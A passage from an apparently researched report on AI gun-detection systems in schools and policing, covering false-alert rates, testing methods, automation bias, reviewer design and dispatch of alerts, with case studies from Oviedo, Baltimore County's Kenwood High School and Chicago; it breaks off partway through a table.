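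The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making unsupported claims about its security scanners. Evolv had told customers that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. The commission alleged that the scanners are just metal detectors marketed as something else, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI and lets certain schools cancel their contracts, the commission announced.

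Schools that use such scanners have to plan for many searches. Upper Darby, near Philadelphia, expected to search 400 to 600 bags a day at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Students there set off the alarm with laptops, binders and, in one case, pipe cleaners for an art project. Pinellas County in Florida paused a scanner trial in April 2026, ten days after it began, to avoid disrupting exams. Students had complained of long lines and false alarms, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines*.

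The Wi-AI trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania shows how little a buyer can learn from a laboratory score. Wi-AI's sensors measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and its software looks for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. According to *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025), Wi-AI's maker, CurvePoint, reported 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in the laboratory.

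"Accuracy" is a poor measure where guns are rare. If it means the share of people a detector classifies correctly, and one student in 10,000 carries a gun, a detector that is switched off is 99.99% accurate. The 4% figure is more useful. If it applies to each person who walks in, a school of 1,000 students should expect 40 false alerts every morning. A superintendent in another pilot district told Reese that students at a typical high school arrive within 20 to 25 minutes. Staff would therefore face a false alert every 30 to 40 seconds.

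The detector performed worse in a real school than in the laboratory. Everyday items set it off, including binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a television station that the system was "not near 95%", as TechSpot reported in November 2026. CurvePoint blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had always been a test site. That is a reasonable defense. Hempfield tried the detector before relying on it and turned it off when it failed, as a careful buyer should, and it is getting its money back.

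For now the school is keeping its OpenGate walk-through scanners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that a student brought a knife into a Philadelphia school that used OpenGate, and that a district spokesperson said the system does not detect knives. A manufacturer can leave such a case out of its hit rate, although parents would surely call it a miss.

Detectors do find real guns, and Carder reports that they found six in one district. Each find may have prevented a shooting, but buyers also need to know how many false alerts the detectors produced and whether staff would have found the guns anyway. Finding fewer guns is just as ambiguous. At a meeting about scanners for Louisville's schools, a speaker called a drop in the number of guns found "a pretty impressive reduction" (Louisville Public Media, 2023). The scanners may have deterred students from bringing guns, or they may have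 missed more of them.

### Distance, angle, light and unfamiliar objects

The farther a gun is from the camera, the fewer pixels the software has to identify it. In a high-definition image 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 90-degree view, a seven-inch pistol seen from the side is about 35 pixels long at 16 feet. At 64 feet, it is fewer than nine pixels long and covers a sixteenth of the area. A phone or a wallet may look much the same at that size.

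Angle can matter as much as distance. A pistol pointed straight at the camera shows little more than its end, which is about an inch wide, or five pixels at 16 feet. Cameras near the ceiling capture the top of the gun, and the hand hides most of the grip. In poor light the camera needs a longer exposure, so moving objects blur. With an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a gun in a hand swinging at five feet per second blurs across two inches, more than a quarter of its length. A bright window behind the person can reduce both hand and gun to a silhouette.

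The software may miss a type of gun that was absent from its training samples, and it may raise an alert for a harmless object that it was never trained to distinguish from a gun. When Hempfield joined the trial, CurvePoint had not yet tested Wi-AI on homemade "ghost guns", though its chief executive was confident that it would recognize those of ordinary shape and size. A school can't predict everything that teenagers will carry through its doors, which is a good reason to test a detector in the building where it will be used.

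### The data a buyer should demand

| Ask for | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Alerts per site per day | Every alert the software raises, and how many remain after each review |
| Confirmed threats | Separate counts of real threats, false alerts and undetermined cases, with later corrections |
| Misses in staged tests | Every attempt, including failures, with the weapon, place, distance and light |
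| Results by location and group | False alerts, misses, armed responses and searches for each site and group of people |

The first two can come from a silent trial, in which the detector runs for several weeks but its alerts go only to a log and no officers are sent. Staff check each alert afterwards. The trial should cover ordinary school days as well as unusual ones, such as a costume day or a band concert. Someone also needs to decide beforehand what counts as a real threat, or an alert about a police officer's pistol may be counted as a success.

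A silent trial will probably include no real attack, so the buyer has to stage some. To test cameras, testers carry inert replicas through an empty building after the buyer has disconnected the alerts from dispatch and warned the police. The buyer should draw the locations at random from a floor plan, because a vendor who chooses them will choose well-lit doorways. Testers should also carry umbrellas, instruments and phones on some walks, and the vendor's reviewers shouldn't know which walks involve a replica. Testing gunshot microphones requires live rounds, which police can fire into a bullet trap at recorded times and places.

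A small test is weak evidence that a detector works. A detector that misses a quarter of guns would still catch all ten in about 6% of ten-gun tests. Testers need about 60 attempts without a miss to conclude with reasonable confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of guns. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 60 successes at the front entrance don't show how well the detector works at the far end of a cafeteria.

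Citywide averages can hide large differences between districts. Two of Chicago's police districts accounted for nearly a quarter of the city's ShotSpotter alerts. Even if alerts were equally reliable everywhere, residents of those districts would see far more needless armed responses than people in areas without microphones. A city should therefore publish the number of such responses per 1,000 residents for each district, and the race and age of the people officers stopped. The staged tests of cameras and scanners should include people of different heights and skin tones, people in dark clothing and wheelchair users. The buyer may need a contract that guarantees access to the necessary data. New York's police told the auditors that ShotSpotter doesn't disclose the exact locations of its sensors, even to the police.

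## Putting a person between the alert and the decision

Companies that sell gun-detecting cameras usually respond to worries about false alerts by saying that people check the alerts. In Baltimore County, those reviewers removed most of the false alerts. But reviewers can judge only what reaches their screens, and they know a machine has already flagged it.

### What the reviewer doesn't know

VOLT's software looks for risks on school cameras. According to Education Week (2025), the company's reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the moment that triggered an alert. A video clip is better than a still picture because an object that looks like a rifle in one frame may turn out to be an umbrella in the next, but the clip still leaves out most of what a person in the hallway would know.

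The reviewer can't see that the student left the band room a minute earlier. Many security cameras record no sound, so screaming and laughing can look alike. A single camera won't show whether people around the corner are running away or queuing for lunch. A reviewer in another state won't know that the drill team practices on Tuesdays. The reviewer also can't ask the student what they're holding, which would often settle the matter in seconds.

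Background knowledge that the software lacks may be the most useful thing a person can add. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professional radiologists with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without background information that the AI lacked. The background information improved their decisions, but the AI's predictions on average did not, partly because the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence. A camera reviewer who sees a gun-like outline in a blurred frame makes the same mistake if the software's alert makes them doubly sure, because both judgments come from the same pixels.

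ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the company hires reviewers who are "very good at identifying guns." That skill helps them tell a pistol from a phone, but a school secretary may be better at telling an attacker from a boy in a costume.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported the best-known experiment on it in a 1999 paper, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated as a warning about modern cockpits.

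In the version of the experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computerized aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid gave no prompt at six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

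Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right. A reviewer of gun alerts is in a much worse position, because nearly all the alerts are false.

Threats the software misses matter just as much. A reviewer who sees only alerts can't catch them, and if the guard who used to watch the monitors now waits for an alert, nobody else will notice them either.

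Skitka ran a follow-up to find out why people follow wrong instructions. In it, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine had failed. The students could see both readings and knew how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and dismissed them. If that is right, a reviewer's screen should show the second camera view by default, because a reviewer in a hurry may not click to open it.

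Simply telling people to check the system does little to reduce these errors. Skitka tested 144 more students and found that they made no fewer errors when they worked in pairs, were ordered to verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but they missed as many events as before. A more recent experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, likewise found that a warning helped non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

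In a more pessimistic 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training cannot prevent it. Experience may even make one half of the problem worse. Mosier's team found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss what the automation missed, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* A reviewer with years in the army or police may therefore still be prone to automation bias.

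### Experiments on targeting

Some newer experiments come closer to decisions about force. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024) asked 135 people to play a drone operator. Participants briefly saw eight pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than chance.

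The participants weren't very confident to begin with and couldn't look at the marked picture again, so it made some sense for them to defer to the robot. A camera reviewer can replay the clip, but that doesn't help much when the video is too dark or distant to settle the question. The reviewer is then about as unsure as the participants were.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. Participants then usually heard the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. A dispatcher who has just taken a half-day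 course from the vendor may well belong to the middle group.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Across all trials, including those where the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers' model gives rates of about 8% and 18%. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets also volunteered for the test and took it three years after the public did.

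Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the same paper. That figure probably overstates their distrust of AI because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

The more useful finding for a buyer is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues read this as good judgment, which is fair, since the cadets had no reason to doubt what they were told. But it also means that sensible, well-trained people will follow a bad detector more often if its seller describes it as proven.

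People's accounts of how much they trust a machine are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets who received advice from a robot or a human, nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

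Reviewers also work under time pressure. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer whose computer reports a gun, when seconds may matter, "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon." The wording of the alert adds to the pressure, because a reviewer who reads "active shooter" has to decide whether to contradict the machine, instead of judging for themselves what a "long dark object, hallway B" might be.

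### Rare guns and alarm fatigue

Months of false alerts push reviewers the other way. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial luggage scans for weapons. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 1%, the share of weapons that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most such misses to mind wandering.

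A camera reviewer has an easier search than a baggage screener because the software usually marks where to look, so reviewers may miss fewer guns than these experiments suggest. But very few alerts show real guns, and a reviewer who has cancelled 500 in a row for umbrellas and phones expects the next one to be another false alarm.

People who review many false alerts can stop checking them carefully, which school-safety specialist Amanda Klinger calls "alarm fatigue". This is hard to spot in a reviewer's record, because so few of Baltimore County's forwarded alerts needed the police that a staff member who cancelled every one without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time.

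A supervisor can also check review times and cancellation rates. If the average review shrinks from 20 seconds to four over a year, and reviewers cancel a growing share of alerts although the software and cameras haven't changed, they have probably stopped looking properly. A reviewer who passes nearly every alert is probably leaving the decision to the software.

### How the clarinet got through

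A trained ZeroEyes reviewer approved the Oviedo alert, but dispatchers later realized that the supposed rifle was probably a band instrument. News accounts differ on how. According to The Washington Post, the dispatchers took a closer look at the flagged image. WKMG News 6, citing the police report, described a further review of the school's security cameras. An investigator would need to know which account is right. If the dispatchers had only the flagged image, the reviewer had enough evidence to doubt the alert, and the fault lay in haste or in the standard the reviewer applied. If they used other footage, the reviewer may have judged the image reasonably but needed a wider view.

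Other evidence was available only inside the building. The officer who searched the classrooms heard no commotion, which counted against an attack in progress. Apparently, nobody in the review process was responsible for calling the front office before the lockdown began.

Afterwards, hardly anyone in charge treated the alert as a mistake. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Alaimo said. The superintendent told a parent that the safety system had worked as intended. The principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy had told police he didn't realize he was holding the clarinet like one.

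Sending an officer on the evidence of that picture may be defensible, but if the company and the district both count the alert as a success, neither has a reason to change the review. The Washington Post also mentions a 2023 lockdown in Clute, Texas, after ZeroEyes falsely reported a rifle. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a human check can fail more than once.

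### Designing a better check

A common proposal is to show reviewers the raw scene before the machine's assessment, so that they form their own view. The evidence for this is mixed. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, a task that border guards also do. Participants got advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time, either immediately or only if they asked for it. Overall accuracy was about the same, because people who had to ask saw less wrong advice but also missed some correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

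Hiding the software's verdict should work better for gun alerts, where the software is wrong far more often than 7.5% of the time. But reviewers know that a clip is on their screen because the software flagged it. A vendor could mix in unflagged clips and require reviewers to type what they see before showing them the word "gun", the box around the object or the score.

Adding a second reviewer helps most if that person has different information, as the arithmetic of correlated checks showed. Skitka's pairs shared the same display and did no better than people working alone. Studies of whether it helps to have two people search the same image for rare targets have had mixed results (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). For a school, the better pair is a remote reviewer with the clip and a staff member with another camera view and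 an intercom. The staff member should assess the alert before learning what the remote reviewer decided.

Planting test alerts is the best-supported way to reduce missed guns. Airports use a system that projects fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and gives screeners immediate feedback when they find one. Becker and colleagues tested a similar method with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. Ordinary displays contained a T 10% of the time. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extras, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

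The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so a reviewer who practices only on pistols may get no better at spotting a sawn-off shotgun. Planted targets seem to work by making people expect more targets, which could also make them report ones that aren't there. Becker's students didn't do this, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised false reports as well as hits. A district should therefore plant clarinets and umbrellas along with inert guns, and score both misses and false reports. The system must also stop every planted alert before it reaches a dispatcher.

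Reviewers' workload needs a limit that applies to the busiest hour. A daily average can understate the peak, because schools in the same time zone open their doors at about the same time. Suppose alerts reach a reviewer at random and each takes 30 seconds to check. At 60 alerts an hour, the reviewer is busy half the time and an alert waits 15 seconds on average. At 108 an hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is two minutes and 15 seconds, longer than many attacks last. In practice, the reviewer would probably spend less time on each clip rather than let alerts wait that long.

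The buyer must also decide what happens when the reviewer isn't sure. If the only buttons are "confirm" and "cancel", an unsure reviewer has to choose one anyway. A third button could lock the nearest doors and call the front office while someone checks another camera. Until that check is complete, no machine should use force, and officers should not receive a message telling them to expect a shooter. The same rule should apply if nobody answers the alert, because otherwise armed police could be sent into a school when a reviewer has only stepped away.

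In a real attack filmed by a bad camera, this default would delay the armed response, perhaps by half a minute. It would delay nothing else, so the school would still get the alert at once and could lock its doors.

### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found that the evidence is against this. The policies therefore legitimize faulty systems, because agencies feel safe adopting the systems and can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green has also pointed out that overseers are often "on a tight schedule"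 with many cases to review.

In Oviedo, Kylee Ciullo, the parent who defended ZeroEyes, argued that the incident was serious enough "that a professional thought the school should go into lockdown." She treated the reviewer's approval as evidence that the alert had been sound, although the reviewer's job was to test the alert.

Reviewers can still be useful. Few people would want everything the software flagged in Baltimore County to go straight to the police. The West Point results and Skitka's training experiment suggest that some people catch more of a machine's errors than others, and that part of the skill can be taught. Green doesn't propose removing people, but wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt the algorithm.

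In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers put clinicians in a realistic simulated ward, gave them some deliberately unsafe AI recommendations and measured whether they rejected the advice or asked a senior colleague for help. A school district could test its vendor's reviewers in the same way, at the workload of a normal Monday morning, and publish how many alerts for harmless objects they passed on and how many alerts for real guns they cancelled. If reviewers pass on half of the false alerts, the district can't honestly call the review a safeguard against needless armed responses.

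Green's objection still partly holds when reviewers pass such a test, because the test measures how well they recognize guns, not whether they can tell a plain-clothes officer from an attacker.

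## Telling armed officers what the machine has seen

Once a reviewer passes an alert, armed officers hear a few words about it by radio or telephone, and those words rarely include the reviewer's doubts. On October 20, 2025, a camera outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County recorded a student holding a bag of chips. The state's inspector general for education later described the object in the recording as an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", according to The Baltimore Banner. Nineteen minutes after the alert, police arrived to deal with "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools.

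### From a possible object to an armed person

A gun alert can mislead the people who receive it without anyone lying. The software flagged an object that shared some features with a firearm. Omnilert's monitoring staff thought the picture closely resembled a gun in someone's hand, so "it was verified and forwarded", a company spokesperson told Griffin (2025). By "verified" the company meant that the picture looked like a gun to a person as well as to the software, but anyone who receives a verified gun alert will probably think somebody has confirmed there is a gun.

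The principal then reported the alert to the school's police officer, who phoned the local precinct. By the time a patrol car was on its way, the report of an object had become a report of a suspicious person. The school's officer was passing on what the principal had seen in a video, but hearing it from a fellow officer must have made it sound first-hand to the precinct.

Dispatch centers also leave out uncertainty because they sort calls into fixed types. While training as a call-taker in Michigan, Gillooly (2019) took a call about a man with a gun in his waistband. The state lets residents carry concealed firearms, so Gillooly wasn't sure that the man was breaking any law. An experienced trainer said to hurry up and enter the call as "man with gun", and within seconds the dispatcher had assigned seven police cars. The label was accurate but didn't convey that the man might have been carrying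 the gun legally. A dispatch system with no code for "object on camera, possibly a gun" will likewise leave out the uncertainty in an alert.

Officers tend to keep the label that dispatch gives a call. In later research by Gillooly, quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental-health or public-assault call as high priority at the scene if dispatch had already done so. Coding a call is very different from firing a gun, but another researcher has tested how a dispatcher's words affect the decision to fire.

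### What a false report of a gun does

Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019) reports an experiment with 306 serving officers from 18 agencies. Each officer carried a laser gun and faced a large video screen. They all first heard a recorded dispatch call describing a possible trespasser. Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, then randomly assigned them to hear nothing more, to hear that the man "appeared to be holding a gun", or to hear that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone".

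*Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) reports that 28% of officers who had heard only the original call shot a man on a screen when he quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. The figure was 62% among officers told of a gun and 6% among those told of a phone.

So the false report added 34 shootings for every 100 encounters, and the correct one prevented 22. The second number is as important as the first, because it suggests that a correction is worth sending even when officers are already on their way. The dispatchers in Oviedo who told an officer that the rifle might be a band instrument sent much the same message as Taylor's phone update.

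Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for whatever fits one's first understanding and overlook the rest. Only 6% of the officers told about a phone fired when the man quickly pulled something from his pocket, far fewer than would be expected under the simpler explanation that officers protect themselves whenever they are in doubt.

The officers seemed unaware of the effect. When asked afterwards why they had or hadn't fired, they often mentioned the motion of the hand, but none mentioned the dispatcher, Taylor said in Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*. An officer may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an investigator that an alert didn't affect a shooting.

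The false report was also hedged. Officers heard only that the man "appeared" to be holding a gun, and 62% still fired. The hedge plainly didn't help enough, but the experiment can't show whether it helped at all, because no group heard a flat statement that he had a gun.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to real encounters. An officer with a laser gun knows that nobody will die, and has probably learned that people in training simulators tend to pull weapons. It is hard to believe that police shoot 28% of real trespassers who quickly take out a phone. Taylor claims only that the messages changed what experienced officers did "in a simulated environment", according to Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*. But all three groups faced the same simulation, so its artificiality can't explain the gap between them. That gap would still matter even if it were a tenth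 as large outside the laboratory.

### A model of the decision to shoot

Taylor's experiment doesn't show how the message affects officers. Officers who expect a gun might arrive readier to fire at anyone, or a phone might look more like a gun to them. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) tried to distinguish between these explanations using the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options.

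The model treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts somewhere between an upper boundary, "shoot", and a lower one, "don't shoot". Each instant of looking moves it up or down a little, with a good deal of random noise, and the person acts when it hits a boundary. Three things determine the outcome:

- The start point is the person's leaning before they see anything.
- The distance between the boundaries is how much evidence they require.
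- The drift rate is how fast, and in which direction, the things they see move the tally on average.

Being readier to fire at anyone moves an officer's start point closer to "shoot", while seeing a phone as more like a gun changes the drift rate. These changes produce different patterns of fast and slow mistakes, so researchers can estimate them separately from people's choices and response times.

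In the first study, 51 police officers and 102 students looked at photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a soda can. They had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the photographs, they read that the suspect was armed. This was true 75% of the time, and the researchers had warned them that it would sometimes be false.

After a false warning, participants chose wrongly for 20.2% of the unarmed men, compared with 14.7% when they had no warning. Officers made fewer mistakes than students, but the warning affected both groups. It mainly changed the drift rate, the speed at which evidence builds up towards a decision. When a man held a harmless object, the evidence against shooting built up more slowly in people who expected a gun.

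The start point also moved, but towards not shooting, which the researchers had not expected. To check the measure, they ran a second study in which students earned points for shooting or for holding back, and the start point moved in the expected direction. The first result therefore still has no good explanation, though people who had just read that a suspect was armed may have been trying to hold themselves back.

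The warning changed what people saw more than how eager they were to shoot. That fits the explanations Taylor's officers gave. If the message makes a hand movement look more threatening, an officer will remember the movement and not the message. The result also suggests that telling officers to keep an open mind may achieve little, because the distortion happens while they are looking.

The model gives a reason to buy time instead. If the tally starts halfway between the boundaries, then in the model's standard form

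chance of a wrong choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(drift × distance))

where e is about 2.72, drift is the average speed towards the right answer and distance is the gap between the boundaries. Take an invented officer with a drift of 1 and boundaries 2 apart, who makes the wrong choice 12% of the time. If a false warning halves the drift, the error rate rises to 27%. The officer can get back to 12% by requiring twice as much evidence. But the evidence is also arriving half as fast, so the average decision takes four times as long. An officer behind a car may have that time, while one standing in the open ten feet from a stranger may not.

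Pressing a button in response to a photograph is even less like police work than using Taylor's simulator, since nobody in the study could step back or shout a question. The false warning also did less damage than in Taylor's experiment, possibly because these participants knew how far to trust the message. But the two tasks differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

Participants also made errors without a warning, failing to shoot 22.0% of the armed men, compared with 15.9% when they had a correct warning. Officers should therefore hear about a possible gun, but in a way that still lets them recognize when the object is a phone.

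### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Omnilert sent the Kenwood alert at 7:04 p.m. The inspector general found that five of its 15 recipients worked for the school system and ten for the county police department. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the three people responsible for judging the alert reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works with schools.

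The principal had opened the text message, followed its link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone this way could cause someone to miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal told investigators about watching the video and trying to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after hearing from police that officers had already cleared the grounds.

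At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

Body-camera footage shows officers ordering several people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching 16-year-old Taki Allen, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. They removed the handcuffs when they found no weapon. They then looked at the picture from the alert, and several of them decided that the object looked more like a bag than a gun. By then they knew what the boy had been carrying, which made the judgment easier than it would have been in the car on the way there. Omnilert's spokesperson maintained that the object looked like a gun to most people.

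Police said the officers had acted properly "based on the information provided at the time." If so, the information was at fault, and the department was partly responsible. One of the people who cancelled the alert worked for the police, and nine or ten others there had received it. The department had word of the cancellation at 7:06, but the officers it sent did not act on it.

The report was also out of date. The picture was 13 minutes old when the principal passed it on, and officers arrived six minutes later. Nobody appears to have reported a shot or a threat in those 19 minutes, which made a real attack less likely. If nine in ten attackers would have made themselves known in that time, the odds of a real attack had fallen to a tenth of what they had been, even before anyone looked at the picture again. An officer can take this into account only if the message includes the time of the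 alert.

Two days after the incident, a district spokesperson told Griffin that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. Six days later, the district promised to remind staff to follow protocol, and told administrators with concerns to contact the safety director or the executive director of schools. The protocol was evidently unclear even to the people explaining it. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but there had been only a few meetings and no individual training. The district produced no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm the in-person training, and nobody can tell whether the principal ignored an instruction or never received one.

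The inspector general found no sign that the software was biased, since it doesn't use race or gender and the position and angle of the hand had triggered the alert. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

The four students' lawsuit adds details that no court has tested. *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the principal sent a screenshot of the footage to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to police. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports a further allegation that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away,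 because "that would have been a real problem." The alleged screenshot matters most for preventing similar incidents, because a copied picture doesn't change when somebody cancels the alert.

Omnilert apologized to the students but defended the review. The company said in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) that staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes "and everyone who received it was notified". According to the principal, that notice went unread until the police had arrived.

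### Fireworks in Chicago

At about 11:30 p.m. on January 25, 2024, three Chicago officers in a marked car were answering a ShotSpotter alert in Auburn Gresham when they saw a boy standing near a home. A loud bang went off as one of them got out, and that officer fired towards the boy. The bang came from fireworks, which video shows the boy lighting as the police approached, and an officer can be heard shouting "shots fired", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). COPA, the city's police oversight office, confirmed that nobody had used a firearm against the officers. The boy was unhurt, and police found no gun.

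Writing for EFF, which wants cities to drop ShotSpotter, Rachel Hochhauser adds that an officer had just asked the boy, "What you doing bro, you good?" That doesn't sound like someone who thought he had found a gunman. Police first reported that they had fired at a "man" who had shot at them. Officers' reports from the scene can also leave out doubt, and an early police account is poor evidence of whether an alert was right.

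The case doesn't prove Hochhauser's view that the alert was to blame for the shots, because a sudden bang a few yards away in the dark might frighten an officer who had received no alert. COPA was still investigating in late February 2024, and the published accounts don't establish whether the original alert came from gunfire or from earlier fireworks. The alert certainly brought three armed people to that street thinking about gunfire, and Taylor's experiment gives good reason to think that this affects how officers interpret what happens next.

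Better cancellation would not have helped here, because there was nothing to cancel. Gunshot alerts have a different weakness. They give a location but usually no description of a suspect, so anyone standing nearby may look like the person who fired. A dispatcher could at least tell officers that the alert came from sound alone, that no caller has seen a gunman, and that fireworks are a common cause of false alerts.

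### Rules for relaying and cancelling an alert

According to The Baltimore Banner, county councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, said after Kenwood that when something goes badly wrong "you have multiple failure points". This is partly encouraging, because fixing any one of several points would have kept the officers away.

On each shift, one named person, with a deputy, should have the authority to send an alert to the police or cancel it. In Charles County, Maryland, which also uses Omnilert, alerts about possible weapons go only to the security team. "Principals are not security experts," the team's director, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin. His staff send the principal a picture and ask who the student is. This draws on the principal's knowledge without inviting a call to the police. Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, but some of the flagged students had been playing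 with toy weapons, so the district presumably counts those alerts as correct. Charles County is also a smaller district than Baltimore County, where a single team might struggle at busy times.

A principal who sees a gun through a window should be free to call 911. Dispatchers can distinguish a direct sighting from an automated alert by asking, "Did you see this yourself, or on a screen?" If the answer is "on a screen", the dispatcher should check the alert's status with the person in charge of it before describing anyone as armed.

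A cancellation has to reach everyone who might act. If each of 15 recipients independently has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them misses it. With three recipients, the chance is 14%. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The second recommendation is the more promising if the app marks the picture itself as cancelled, because people who enlarge the picture will then see the mark. Each recipient should also have to acknowledge the cancellation, so that someone can telephone those who haven't.

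The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The person who cancels an alert therefore needs a direct line to the dispatcher, who must tell every car and hear each one confirm. A cancellation should withdraw only the alert, so officers should keep responding if a teacher has separately reported seeing a gun.

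Most of the district's own remedies were reminders and retraining. These may help, but people forget, and a drill is a better check. The district can send a test alert, cancel it, and ten minutes later ask the patrol officers on duty what they have heard. Everyone involved, including the officers, must know beforehand that it is a test.

**The message should state its source and its doubts.** A dispatcher with the right information could have described the Kenwood alert like this:

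| What officers need to know | What the dispatcher could have said |
|---|---|
| Source | Camera software flagged an object in someone's hand. |
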